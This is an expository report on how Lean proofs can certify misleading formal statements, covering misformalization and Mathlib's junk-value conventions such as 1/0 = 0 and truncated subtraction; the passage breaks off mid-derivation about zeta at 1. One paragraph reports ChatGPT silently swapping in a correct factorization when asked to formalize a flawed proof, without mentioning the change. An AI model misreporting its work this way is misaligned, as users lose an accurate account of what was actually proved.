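# Formally proved but misleading statements, and the conventions of proof libraries that hide behind them

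## What a proof checker certifies and what it leaves to the reader

A proof assistant is a program in which people, and increasingly AI systems, write mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language. The program checks each step of a proof against fixed rules of logic, and a successful check leaves very little room for doubt about the proof. The program does not check whether the formal statement matches the claim that somebody meant to translate. The translator may have dropped a condition, or used a library function without knowing that it returns 0 for 1/0. The proof will still pass, and the theorem will be formally proved but misleading.

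Mathematicians use Lean more than any other proof assistant. Leonardo de Moura introduced it in 2013, while at Microsoft, and it is now open source. Most people who write mathematics in Lean take their definitions from Mathlib, a community library that grew out of Lean's core library in 2017. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, reports that Mathlib has nearly 300,000 theorems, over 100,000 definitions and 2.5 million lines of code. An author who uses a Mathlib definition also adopts any conventions that contributors built into it.

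### A theorem read aloud

Lean's home page displays a short theorem about prime numbers. Here it is with the variables renamed and the proof left out:

```
def IsPrime (p : Nat) := 1 < p ∧ ∀ d, 1 < d → d < p → ¬ d ∣ p

theorem exists_prime_factor :
    ∀ n : Nat, 1 < n → ∃ p, IsPrime p ∧ p ∣ n := by
  sorry
```

The first line defines `IsPrime`, a property of a natural number p (`Nat`, which in Lean includes 0). The definition, which follows the sign `:=`, is that 1 is less than p and (`∧`) for every (`∀`) d, if 1 is less than d, then (`→`) if d is less than p, d does not (`¬`) divide (`∣`) p. In other words, p is larger than 1 and has no divisor strictly between 1 and itself.

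The next part is the theorem that every natural number above 1 has a prime factor. It is written as "for every natural number n, if 1 is less than n, then there exists (`∃`) a p such that p is prime and p divides n." The proof belongs after `by`, and `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

Deleting `1 < p ∧` from the definition leaves the theorem's text unchanged but makes the theorem trivial, because 1 then counts as prime and divides every number. So "formal statement" has to mean the theorem together with every definition it uses, directly or through other definitions.

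### From problem to verdict

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes how a formal result is produced and reported. It starts with an informal problem, such as an olympiad question or a conjecture in a paper. A person or an AI system turns this into a formal statement. A prover, here an AI system that searches for proofs, produces a candidate proof of the statement. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every proof step, accepts or rejects the candidate. Finally, somebody reports the outcome, perhaps as a benchmark score or as news that a conjecture has been settled.

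The kernel certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement. It does not detect errors in the informal problem or in its translation into that statement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a benchmark problem whose English text swapped two variables in the solution of an equation, so even the most careful translation would have reproduced the mistake.

Lean's developers make the same distinction in *Validating a Lean Proof*, part of the official Lean Language Reference. They write that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, "but not whether it is the intended statement". They describe a series of checks, each stricter than the last. One command lists the axioms a theorem depends on. Ordinary mathematics needs only three standard ones, including the axiom of choice, and any leftover `sorry` appears in the list. The strictest check uses a tool named comparator. A trusted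 person writes the statement in a separate file, and comparator rebuilds the submitted proof in isolation and confirms that it proves that statement. All of these checks assume that the formal statement is right, and the developers list human error in the trusted file among the things comparator cannot rule out.

AI has made this gap matter more. Autoformalization is the translation of informal mathematics into a formal language by an AI system. A 2026 university lecture, *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, separates it into writing the statement and finding a proof of a fixed statement. The difficulty in the first job is getting the meaning right, and in the second it is search. A system that makes a mistake in a proof gets an error message and can try again, but a mistranslated statement often compiles without one.

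### What there is left to read

Most of the human work in formal proof used to go into writing the proofs. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing took about 20 work-years, by Hales's figures. In August 2026 Anthropic's model Claude wrote a complete 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

Nobody has to read those 13 million lines to know that the theorem holds. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, the proof uses only the three standard axioms, and comparator confirmed that its final statement matches the one already in Mathlib. A mathematician can quickly read the definitions behind that statement, since it unfolds to four lines of them, as Clason, Helin and colleagues (2026) note in *Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI*, an account of a Lean library that AI agents wrote for them.

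Other statements depend on many more definitions. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean, gives two examples. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, with no proof attached, relied on more than 10,000 lines of new code because Mathlib did not yet have the definitions it needed. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists every basic building block of finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, in a library that AI systems wrote. The post's author had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the "sporadic" groups on the list.

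The length of a proof is a poor guide to how much a reader has to take on trust. That depends on how many definitions the statement relies on, and on who has read them.

### Hypotheses and conclusions

Most theorems have the form "for all x, H(x) implies C(x)", where H stands for the hypotheses and C for the conclusion. In the prime-factor theorem, x is the number n, H(n) is "1 < n", and C(n) is "some prime divides n". Suppose the intended claim has this form and the formal statement is "for all x, H′(x) implies C′(x)". The formal statement is faithful if it makes the same mathematical claim. If it compiles but is not faithful, it is a misformalization, which can arise in four ways.

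The formal statement is *weaker* than the intended claim if H′ demands more than H, or if C′ delivers less than C. It is *stronger* if H′ demands less or C′ delivers more, and then it may well be false. It is *vacuous* if no x satisfies H′ at all, which is weakness taken to its limit. And it is *about something else* if its clauses do not line up with the intended ones in either direction. Small changes to the prime-factor theorem produce all four:

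| H′(n) | C′(n) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 < n and n is even | some prime divides n | Weaker: true, but no use for odd n |
| n ≠ 1 | some prime divides n | Stronger and still true: it now covers 0, which every prime divides |
| no hypothesis | some prime divides n | Stronger and false: no prime divides 1 |
| 1 < n and n < 1 | some prime divides n | Vacuous |
| 1 < n | some prime is larger than n | About something else, though true |

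A stronger hypothesis makes a theorem weaker, because users must establish more before they can apply it. Suppose the formal theorem assumes H′(x), the intended claim assumes H(x), and both conclude C(x). If H′(x) implies H(x) for every x, then the intended claim implies the formal theorem, since any x that satisfies H′ also satisfies H, and so C(x) holds. The reverse argument fails at any x that satisfies H but not H′, because the formal theorem does not apply there. Strengthening the conclusion instead makes a theorem stronger, because users can derive more from it.

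The first version of the library that Clason and colleagues describe contained a good example of accidental weakening.

In the informal lemma, U and V are subspaces of a Hilbert space. If U is finite-dimensional and has smaller dimension than V, then V contains a nonzero vector orthogonal to U. The AI agents expressed "dimension" with a Mathlib function that returns 0 for every infinite-dimensional space. When V is infinite-dimensional, the formal hypothesis therefore requires the dimension of U to be less than 0, which is impossible. The formal lemma is true and useful, but it covers only finite-dimensional V, which is less than Clason and colleagues had asked for.

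The Xena post has a case of the opposite kind, a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that ranges over all natural numbers a, b and c, though Fermat meant only positive ones. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 with exponent 3 refutes the formal version. The statement still compiles, and the problem would show up only when someone tried to prove it.

A missing hypothesis does not always do such damage. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite a linear algebra exercise whose formal version omits the condition that the vector space V is finite-dimensional. The theorem holds without this condition, although they describe it as necessary. The exercise asks for a subspace of V that meets the null space of a linear map only in 0 and has the same image as V. Any complement of the null space works, and the axiom of choice, which Lean includes, guarantees that one exists even when V is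 infinite-dimensional. The formal version is unfaithful to the textbook, but it is true and stronger than the original.

The lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* illustrates vacuity with a faulty formalization of the claim that every prime above 2 is odd. The formal statement takes a prime p, adds the hypothesis p = 4, and concludes that p is odd. Lean accepts the proof because no prime equals 4 and anything follows from a contradiction.

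"The same claim" is harder to define than these examples suggest. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) counts a formal statement as faithful if it is provably equivalent to the versions that competent mathematicians would accept, allowing for a small share of exceptions. This definition rightly tolerates differences of notation. It also rightly requires implication in both directions, because a strictly stronger statement has all the consequences of the intended one and would pass a test of consequences alone. Taken literally, though, the definition is too permissive. Any two theorems that Lean can prove are provably equivalent, whatever they are about, because each can be proved without using the other. By that standard, Fermat's Last Theorem is equivalent to the existence of infinitely many primes. A useful comparison has to go clause by clause, H′ against H and C′ against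 C.

A finished proof is evidence against errors that would make its statement false, but not against errors that would make it weaker than intended. The Xena post describes the proof by Axiom's system as "by far the strongest evidence" that Axiom's classification theorem is stated correctly. If the definition of one sporadic group were wrong, the list would probably be missing a group, so the formal theorem would be false and have no valid proof. But a list that included too many groups, or a definition of "simple group" that was too narrow, would weaken the theorem and, if anything, make it easier to prove.

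### Three questions about a verified result

When someone announces that Lean has verified a paper, a listener might take this to mean that the formal proof is valid, that the formal statement is faithful to the paper's, or that the formal proof follows the paper's argument.

The kernel checks whether a proof is valid. Bugs in the kernel are a real but separate problem. In July 2026, it accepted an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture because of a bug, which Lean's developers fixed within an hour of it being reported (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*).

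A valid formal proof does not show that the formal statement matches the informal one. In October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical papers, a large minority of them with Lean code. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) report in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that many of the paired informal and formal texts "diverge in subtle or significant ways". According to the Xena post, the Lean code for around 38 of 290 results does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One of these papers claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the same paper. A reader who saw only that the paper came with verified code could easily assume that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture.

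This report considers whether a formal proof follows the informal one only in cases that depend on it. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) calls this property "proof faithfulness", and a formal proof can lack it even when the formal statement is perfect. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1, along with a bad proof that factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write that argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factorization without mentioning the change and returned a valid proof of the theorem, although the submitted argument was still wrong.

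Clason and colleagues found a less artificial example in their own library. Their agents worked from informal proofs that relied on a general convergence theorem, and produced valid formal proofs that never used it. The theorem turned out not to apply where the informal proofs invoked it, and the success of the formal proofs had hidden this gap in the informal ones.

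## Why proof libraries give every function a value everywhere

Every function in Lean has a type that specifies its possible inputs and outputs. Lean's logic has only *total functions*, which return a value for every input their type allows. Division of real numbers has the type `ℝ → ℝ → ℝ`, so it takes two real numbers and returns a real number. Because 0 is a real number, `1 / 0` is a valid expression and must equal some real number.

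The problem also arises outside type theory. Kerber asked on the mailing list of Isabelle, another proof assistant, why 1/0 equals 0 there. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, replied that classical predicate logic has no partial functions either, so "any model must give 1/0 some value or other".

On paper, mathematicians simply never divide by 0. The designers of a library have to decide what happens if somebody does.

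### One sum in four styles

One option is to return a *junk value*, a conventional value that a library function returns where the mathematical function is undefined. Lean's ordinary division does this, and its junk value is 0. The three alternatives below all use ordinary division internally (Lean also wants the word `noncomputable` before each definition):

```
def divProof (a b : ℝ) (h : b ≠ 0) : ℝ := a / b

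def divOption (a b : ℝ) : Option ℝ :=
  if b = 0 then none else some (a / b)

def divPart (a b : ℝ) : Part ℝ := ⟨b ≠ 0, fun _ => a / b⟩
```

`divProof` takes a third input, h, which is a proof that b is not 0. `divOption` returns either a real number or the marker `none`. `divPart` returns a partially defined value, which consists of a condition and a number that exists when the condition holds. Here is a/b + c/d in each style, where `hb` and `hd` are proofs that b and d are not 0:

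| Style | a/b + c/d | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Proof required | `divProof a b hb + divProof c d hd` | A real number |
| Optional value | `do return (← divOption a b) + (← divOption c d)` | A real number or `none` |
| Partially defined | `do return (← divPart a b) + (← divPart c d)` | A real number, on condition that b ≠ 0 and d ≠ 0 |
| Junk value | `a / b + c / d` | A real number |

Paulson (2021), in *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?*, traces the idea of requiring a proof that the divisor is not 0 to AUTOMATH, Nicolaas de Bruijn's pioneering system. De Bruijn soon found that he also needed a rule to stop the value of x/y from depending on which proof of y ≠ 0 the author supplied. Mathlib has a division of this kind, written `/ₚ`, but few people use it, because the proofs pile up when divisions are nested. When Boldt (2025), in *Division by zero; integrating non-integrable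 functions*, complained about Lean's convention on the community's chat forum, the Mathlib contributor Jireh Loreaux invited him to write 1/((2/3) + (4/5)) with `/ₚ`. The outer division needs a proof that 2/3 + 4/5 is not 0, and that proof has to sit inside the expression. It can also block later steps. If an author tries to replace the divisor with something equal to it, the attached proof is still about the original divisor, and Lean may refuse the replacement.

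Optional values avoid those proofs, but anything computed from them becomes optional too. The ordinary `+` on real numbers cannot add two optional numbers, so adding them requires `do` notation, which unpacks each value with `←` and returns `none` if either is missing. In the thread *37* (Buzzard, 2020), Jason Rute observed that rounding a quotient down to a natural number would then give an optional natural number, and so on through the library. In *Unsatisfying conventions?* (Tang, 2025), Loreaux noted that an optional-valued derivative has the wrong type to be differentiated again. Optional values also still allow odd theorems. Rute pointed out that "there is an a with 1/a = 1/(a + a)" becomes true, because both sides are `none` when a is 0.

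Partially defined values need the same notation, but they can express claims about where an expression makes sense. In *Lean does not panic when division by zero* (Inoue, 2025), somebody asked how to state that the square root of x/(x − 1) is defined exactly when x ≤ 0 or x > 1. Kenny Lau stated this using partially defined versions of division and square root, and proved it in two lines. With junk values there is no direct way to state it, because the expression has a value for every x.

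### The case for junk values

The standard defence is *Division by zero in type theory: a FAQ*, an essay that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, published on the Xena blog in July 2020. Lean users still link to it whenever a newcomer raises the subject. *XenaProject blog posts* (Huisinga, 2020), the thread where Lean users discussed the essay, quotes a passage about square roots. According to the passage, the square root function accepts negative numbers and returns garbage for them, and "it is in the theorems where one puts the non-negativity hypotheses".

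The convention cannot cause a contradiction, because it only defines a new function. *An introduction to the real numbers*, a set of Lean course notes from Imperial College London, gives the example of a function f with f(x) = √x for x ≥ 0 and f(x) = 37 for x < 0. Defining f does not break mathematics. Lean defines division in the same way, with a/b equal to a times the inverse of b when b ≠ 0, and equal to 0 when b = 0. This agrees with ordinary division whenever b ≠ 0. Paulson calls such a definition "conservative", meaning that a theorem that does not mention the new function is as safe as it was before, even if its proof uses the function.

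Lean defines x/0 as 0, so some laws of division hold even when the denominator is 0. For example, (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c is the usual law when c ≠ 0, and when c = 0 it becomes 0 = 0 + 0, which is also true. The Lean theorem therefore needs no condition on c. The law (a/b)·b = a does need a condition, because at b = 0 the left side is 0·0 = 0, and the equation fails for every a other than 0. Mathlib's version therefore has a *guard*, a hypothesis that excludes junk values, which in this case is b ≠ 0.

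The condition that the divisor be nonzero blocks the familiar "proofs" that 1 = 0. Multiplying both sides of 1/0 = 0 by 0 gives (1/0)·0 = 0. Reaching 1 = 0 then means replacing (1/0)·0 with 1, and the only theorem that allows this requires a proof that 0 ≠ 0. Wayne (2018), in *1/0 = 0*, found that nearly every counterargument readers sent him relied on the mistaken assumption that 0 has a multiplicative inverse once 1/0 has a value.

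The guarded law also settles whether Lean's division is "really" division, as Riccardo Brasca argued in *Opaque junk values for partial functions* (Voss, 2023). If b ≠ 0 and q·b = a, then q must be the ordinary quotient, so any function that satisfies the guarded law agrees with ordinary division whenever the divisor is nonzero.

Defining x/0 as 0 is practical because it keeps the law (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c true even when c = 0. If x/0 were some constant k, the law would become k = k + k at c = 0, which is true only if k = 0. With any other constant, anyone using the law would have to prove c ≠ 0 first.

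Voss had suggested hiding the junk value instead, so that nobody could prove odd equations with it. Gabriel Ebner replied that if the whole library shared one hidden value, x/0 would still equal the remainder of x on division by 0. A separate hidden value for each function would fix that, but (a/b)² + 1 > 0 would still be provable for b = 0, because it holds whatever real number a/b is. Hiding the value would also lose the unguarded laws, since nobody can prove k = k + k for an unknown k. By the end of the thread, Voss agreed that n/0 = 0 was the best choice for Lean.

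### Readers who assume the ordinary meaning

None of this helps a reader who does not know the convention. Boldt wrote that when he sees a/b = 0, he concludes that a = 0 without considering that b might be 0. Loreaux answered that Mathlib's contributors accept the risk of misreading in exchange for convenience. Bhavik Mehta granted that the convention "can lead to reasonable looking statements not meaning what they should mean".

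Whether a missing guard does harm depends on where it is missing. In Voss's thread, Eric Wieser gave the example "there is an x with 2/x = 3/x". Lean can prove this by taking x = 0, although most mathematicians would call it false or meaningless. With the guard x ≠ 0 added, Lean can prove that no such x exists. A missing guard is harmless when the variable belongs to a "for all" at the front of the theorem, because dropping a hypothesis there only makes the theorem stronger. If the unguarded version is false at 0, it can't be proved.

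Hypotheses are riskier because the convention can make one false, which leaves the theorem vacuous. In Lean, 1/0 = 0, so the safe-looking assumption "1/x ≠ 0 for all x" is false. Martin Dvořák, who raised this case, thought this was probably the only kind of assumption that might fool anybody, and doubted that a theorem would ever contain it.

A guard would not have fixed the lemma about dimensions in the previous section, because the junk value there stood for infinity, which is a valid dimension in ordinary mathematics.

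Jeremy Avigad, a logician who has worked on Lean since its early years, raised a broader worry in Huisinga's thread. He wrote that it would be disconcerting if an important formal theorem turned out to be false once somebody changed the value of 1/0, and there was no good way to find out whether this could happen. Mario Carneiro, another logician, replied that one can tell "by looking at" the definitions, which a careful reader has to do anyway. Only divisions in the final statement matter, and if a guard covers each of them, the theorem also holds for ordinary division. Avigad objected that a statement may rest on definitions that use division "all the way down". One would have to unfold them all and show that no divisor is ever 0, and might as well then translate the theorem automatically into a version with explicit preconditions. Carneiro agreed that a program could do much of this checking,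 though definitions that use division by zero on purpose would be hard for it to handle.

Carneiro's answer is much more comforting for a statement that unfolds to four lines of definitions than for one that rests on thousands.

### Definitions that come to depend on a junk value

Some objectors in Voss's thread worried about proofs that divide by zero along the way. Wieser replied that this makes no difference to the theorem. The proof can be read as first defining a new operation, "Lean division", with x/0 = 0. A proof may define any operation, so using this one cannot make a division-free conclusion any less true.

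Definitions can come to depend on junk values. Buzzard's *guaranteed junk value* (2024) describes formalizing a power series whose textbook sum starts at n = 1. Its coefficients depend on the divisors of n, and 0 has infinitely many divisors, so the term for n = 0 makes no sense on paper. Starting at 0 was easier in Lean, and it worked because Mathlib's set of divisors of 0 happens to be empty, which made the extra term 0. Buzzard then wondered whether anyone had guaranteed that this value would not change. He thought that Mathlib's square root of −1 had changed at least once.

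If a junk value changes, a proof that relied on it usually stops compiling, but a definition that relied on it may still compile and describe a different object. Loreaux advised against definitions that rely on uncontrolled junk values, though theorems may use them. The value of division by 0 is safer to rely on, because Mathlib's definition of a field requires the inverse of 0 to be 0. Others suggested recording a junk value in a small theorem, but a later contributor could change that theorem too.

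Carneiro was more relaxed. He argued that the best junk value is the one that makes the most nice theorems true, so each good use of a value makes it "a little less junk". He compared the choice to the debate over whether 1 should count as a prime, which mathematicians settled by seeing which option gave better theorems. Anyone who changed a value would also see what broke inside Mathlib, but projects that build on Mathlib would not see what broke in their own code until they updated.

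### Could partial functions be made comfortable?

Some critics accept all of Buzzard's defence but still think Lean's designers should have tried harder. Avigad would prefer division to require a proof that the divisor is nonzero, which automation would supply so that users rarely had to think about it. In Voss's thread, Reid Barton said he was "fairly convinced that the mathlib wisdom on this is just wrong". He argued that authors nearly always need to know that their expressions are well defined, and that later automation can use those facts if authors pass them to the functions as inputs.

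Carneiro thought it "mostly wishful thinking" that a proof assistant could create and prove these obligations without interrupting the user. Buzzard pointed out that a mathematician sees at once that √(x² + 1) is not 0, while a program has to find a proof.

The proof assistant IMPS, from the 1990s, used a free logic, in which one can reason directly about whether an expression is defined. Paulson told the Isabelle list that such systems "never catch on because they are tiresome to use", since they generally make the user show that every subexpression of a large expression is defined. That is good evidence about people working with the automation of the time, but little evidence about what better automation could do. Voss returned to the subject in January 2026 and defended 1/0 = 0 as an acceptable trade-off only until the tools are good enough.

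### What other proof assistants do

Isabelle/HOL, the most widely used version of Isabelle, makes the same choice as Lean. Paulson recalls that n/0 = 0 began as a by-product of a recursive definition he wrote for an early version of the system, and that people later noticed how convenient it was. Rocq (formerly Coq) also has a/0 = 0 in its integer library. Tiwari questioned this in *Division and Mod by 0*, and one reply described the library's function as "extended division", which matches conventional division in every formula that a mathematician would be allowed to write.

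According to Wayne, Agda and Idris, two languages built on dependent types, do not let the user write 1/0. In Agda, division takes a proof that the divisor is not 0, but the user can often leave this proof out. Mulligan (2015), in *Adventures in Formalization 4*, explains that Agda first tries to find the proof automatically. This is close to what Avigad wanted for Lean.

Part of the difference comes from logic. The definition "if b = 0 then 0, else the usual quotient" assumes that every real number either is 0 or is not. Constructive mathematics does not assume this, because no general procedure can decide whether a real number is 0, so constructive libraries need another approach. Classical logic allows junk values but does not require them. For example, PVS is a classical system, but it has a type of nonzero real numbers for divisors and generates a proof obligation whenever it cannot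 establish that a divisor has this type.

### When AI writes the proofs

In June 2020, a week before Buzzard published his essay, Rute wondered whether theorem provers would have easy-to-use partial functions before there was "AI which formalizes mathematics for us". He would have guessed that the partial functions would come first.

AI weakens the argument for junk values, which is mostly that they save work. If a law holds without the condition that something is not 0, its users don't have to prove that condition each time they apply it. Discussing their own AI-written library, Clason and colleagues say that junk values are convenient for people who write proofs by hand, but that longer proofs are "of little consequence" when AI produces them. Misreadings are as much of a problem as before, because people still have to read the statements.

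One example in Clason and colleagues' library is the Moore–Penrose inverse, a generalized inverse of a linear operator. In infinite dimensions, it may be defined on only part of the space. The agents first wrote it as a function on the whole space that returns 0 outside its proper domain. This saved no work, because every later use had to assume that the input lay in that domain and derive the same facts again. The researchers had the agents replace it with a partially defined linear map, which took several hours of computing.

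Even when proofs are easy to produce, an expression like `1 /ₚ ...` with a proof inside it is harder to read than the junk-valued version. Listing a guard among the hypotheses is a better compromise, since `a / b` keeps its usual form and the reader can see that b is not 0. Authors who build on Mathlib need such guards anyway, because the functions they take from it still return junk values.

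## Library conventions that change what a statement says

Authors can add the right guards only if they know which functions return junk values, and Mathlib has no complete list of these functions. The closest is a page of common pitfalls on the Lean community's website. While drafting that page, Voss (2025) asked other users for suggestions in *Documenting lean pitfalls* and warned that the page's list of such functions was far from comprehensive. Alex Meiburg replied that an "index of junk values" would be worth maintaining, and started one as a test file for Mathlib.

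The same convention can weaken a statement, make it false, or make it trivial (true because of the junk value alone), depending on the rest of the statement.

### Arithmetic

The third column below lists claims that someone might copy into Lean word for word. Some make sense in ordinary mathematics, and others are nonsense. All variables are natural numbers except x, which is real.

| Rule | Lean can prove | Claim | In Lean, the claim is |
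|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction stops at 0 | `(5 - 10 : ℕ) = 0` | If n − 5 = 0, then n = 5 | False, because of n = 3 |
| Division rounds down | `(10 / 4 : ℕ) = 2` | Some n has n/2 = (n + 1)/2 | Trivial, because of n = 0 |
| Dividing by 0 gives 0 | `(1 / 0 : ℝ) = 0` | Some x has 1/x = 0 | Trivial, because of x = 0 |
| The remainder of n on division by 0 is n | `7 % 0 = 7` | The remainder is always smaller than the divisor | False when the divisor is 0 |
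| The natural numbers include 0 | `∃ n : ℕ, n = 0` | Some a and b have a² = 2b² | Trivial, because of a = b = 0 |

The last claim would make √2 rational if a and b were positive.

Oliver Nash gave a memorable example of truncated subtraction, which puzzled Srinivas (2023), in *junk values*, until another user explained it:

```
example : 12^3 - (10^3 + 9^3) = 0 := rfl
```

With the proof `rfl`, Lean computes both sides and checks that they agree. The first cube is 1728, and the other two add up to 1000 + 729 = 1729. The difference should be −1, but the natural numbers have no −1, so Lean returns 0.

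Subtraction on Lean's natural numbers gives 0 whenever the ordinary result would be negative, so 12³ − (10³ + 9³), which is 1728 − 1729, equals 0. In ordinary arithmetic, that equation would mean that 12³ = 10³ + 9³, which would refute Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem for exponent 3 can be stated as "c³ − (a³ + b³) is never 0 for positive a, b and c". This is true for integers but false for Lean's natural numbers, where a = b = c = 1 is a simple counterexample because 1 − 2 is also 0.

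Kyle Miller pointed out in Srinivas's thread that such cases are easy to detect, because Lean can also prove that 12³ is less than 10³ + 9³. He recommended moving to the integers before subtracting. Terence Tao suggested avoiding subtraction altogether. If a claim about every n ≥ 1 mentions n − 1, the author can restate it for n + 1, where n is any natural number, so that the old n − 1 becomes n. Subtraction needs the same care in Mathlib's type of nonnegative real numbers, where 2 − 3 is also 0.

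Converting natural numbers to integers avoids truncated subtraction only if the conversion happens before the subtraction. A *coercion* is a function that converts a value from one type to another. Lean inserts many coercions automatically and displays them as an upward arrow. If a and b are natural numbers, `↑a - ↑b` is their true difference as an integer, while `↑(a - b)` is the truncated difference converted to an integer. For a = 2 and b = 3, these are −1 and 0.

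Problems with numerals are harder to spot because a numeral's type is often not shown. Lean's documentation page *Natural numbers* defines an integer function f by f(x) = x − 1 and evaluates f(3 − 5). The answer is −3, because f expects an integer, so Lean reads 3 and 5 as integers. When the context doesn't determine the type, Lean reads numerals as natural numbers, and 3 − 5 is 0.

The same default catches people who write a square root as a power:

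```
example (x : ℝ) : x ^ (1 / 2) = 1 := by norm_num
```

In Lean, `x ^ (1 / 2)` is 1 even when x is real, because Lean reads the exponent as a quotient of natural numbers and rounds it down to 0. Writing the exponent as `(1 / 2 : ℝ)` gives the intended power. Integer division also rounds, so −1/2 is −1. Meiburg mentioned that in the type of positive natural numbers, 1/5 is 1 because the type has no 0.

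Lean's display may not show the type of an exponent, even to a careful reader. In an example Sabbir Rahman contributed to Voss's thread, a hypothesis and the goal both appear as `y ^ 3 = 10`, but the hypothesis does not prove the goal because the 3 is a natural number in one and a real number in the other.

Arithmetic in some types wraps around instead of stopping at 0. `Fin n` is the type of natural numbers below n, used to number the entries of a list or the coordinates of a point. In `Fin 3`, 2 + 2 is 1. The harmless-looking claim that i < i + 1 is therefore false for the largest i. Kevin Buzzard said that people regularly ask why 2 + 2 works in `Fin 3`. He had proposed removing addition from `Fin n`, and later making it stop at n − 1, but neither idea "went down well".

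### Analysis

Junk values in analysis often take the place of a limit or other object that does not exist. Here x is a real number and S is a set of real numbers.

| Rule | Lean can prove | Claim | In Lean, the claim is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The square root of a negative number is 0 | `√(-4 : ℝ) = 0` | Some x has √x = x + 1 | Trivial, because of x = −1 |
| log 0 is 0, and log(−x) is log x | `Real.log (-1) = 0` | If log x = 0, then x = 1 | False, because of x = 0 and x = −1 |
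| A derivative that does not exist is 0 | `deriv (fun x : ℝ => abs x) 0 = 0` | A function whose derivative is 0 everywhere is constant | False for a function with a single jump |
| The integral of a non-integrable function is 0 | `(∫ x in Set.Ioi (1 : ℝ), 1 / x) = 0` | The integral of 1/x from 1 to infinity is at most 5 | Trivial |
| An infinite sum that does not converge absolutely is 0 | `(∑' n : ℕ, 1 / (n + 1 : ℝ)) = 0` | 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is at most 1 | Trivial |
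| The supremum of an unbounded or empty set is 0 | `sSup (Set.univ : Set ℝ) = 0` | Every element of S is at most the supremum of S | False if S has no upper bound and contains a positive number |

The rule for infinite sums requires *absolute* convergence, which means the series must still converge when every term is replaced by its absolute value. The series 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + … converges to π/4, but not absolutely. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) mentions that Mathlib has this theorem. Mathlib states it as a limit of partial sums. With Mathlib's ordinary summation sign, `∑'`, the series sums to 0, so an author who writes the textbook equation with that sign gets a false statement. Similarly, the integral of (sin x)/x from 0 to infinity is π/2 as a limit, but 0 with Mathlib's ordinary integral sign.

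These two cases are harder to notice than √(−4), because each expression has a value in ordinary mathematics but Lean returns a different one. A reader who checks that the expression is defined on paper will find nothing wrong.

Boldt worried about a theorem near the end of a standard Lean textbook. It is the rule for changing variables in an integral:

∫_{f(S)} g(y) dy = ∫_S |det f′(x)| g(f(x)) dx

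The theorem assumes that f is injective and differentiable on S, but not that g is integrable. Boldt feared that one integral might be 0 because it did not exist, while the other existed and was 0. Sébastien Gouëzel answered that a sanely written library should have a companion theorem to rule this out. Mathlib has one, immediately before the change-of-variables theorem. It establishes that the integrand on the left is integrable exactly when the one on the right is, so either both integrals exist and agree, or neither exists and both are 0 by convention. The change-of-variables theorem is sound and useful, but a reader cannot learn this from its statement alone.

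The convention for suprema causes trouble even when the set is bounded. Floris van Doorn suggested this example for the pitfalls page:

```
example : (⨆ (x : ℝ) (_ : x < -3), x) = 0
```

The expression equals 0 in Lean, although it looks like the supremum of all numbers below −3, which is −3. Lean parses it as two suprema, one inside the other. For each real number x, the inner one ranges over all *proofs* that x < −3. If x is −5, a proof exists and the inner supremum is −5. If x is 37, no proof exists, so the inner supremum is that of an empty set, which is 0. The outer supremum ranges over the numbers below −3 together with 0, and the largest of these is 0.

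Joseph Myers had warned about the same problem with infima, where it can make an upper bound trivial to prove. If an author writes the infimum of all numbers above 3 in this style, its value in Lean is 0 instead of 3, so one can prove that it is at most 1. Buzzard called the issue "terrifying". Applying `sSup` or `sInf` directly to the set of numbers avoids it.

### The zeta function at 1

For complex numbers s with real part above 1, the Riemann zeta function ζ(s) is the sum of 1/nˢ over all positive integers n. It extends smoothly to all other complex numbers except 1, where Mathlib gives it a value that nobody chose. The Riemann hypothesis is that all its zeros have real part 1/2, apart from the "trivial" ones at the negative even integers.

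The formal version of the Riemann hypothesis that Loeffler first announced for Mathlib amounted to the claim that if s is not a negative even integer and ζ(s) = 0, then s has real part 1/2. Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed that this covers s = 1. Nobody knew what junk value Mathlib gave ζ(1), but if it were 0, then 1 would be a zero with the wrong real part, and the formal statement would be false for a reason unrelated to the hypothesis itself.

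Loeffler and Stoll explain how they worked it out. Mathlib builds ζ from a function Λ₀ that has a genuine value everywhere. Away from s = 0, the construction is

ζ(s) = g(s) · (Λ₀(s) − 1/s − 1/(1 − s)), where g(s) = π^(s/2) / Γ(s/2).

At s = 1, the last fraction is 1/0, which Lean evaluates as 0. Since Γ(1/2) = √π, the factor g(1) is 1, so Mathlib's ζ(1) is Λ₀(1) − 1.

To find that number, take s close to 1 but not equal to it. Rearranging the construction gives

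ζ(s) − g(s)/(s − 1) = g(s) · (Λ₀(s) − 1/s).

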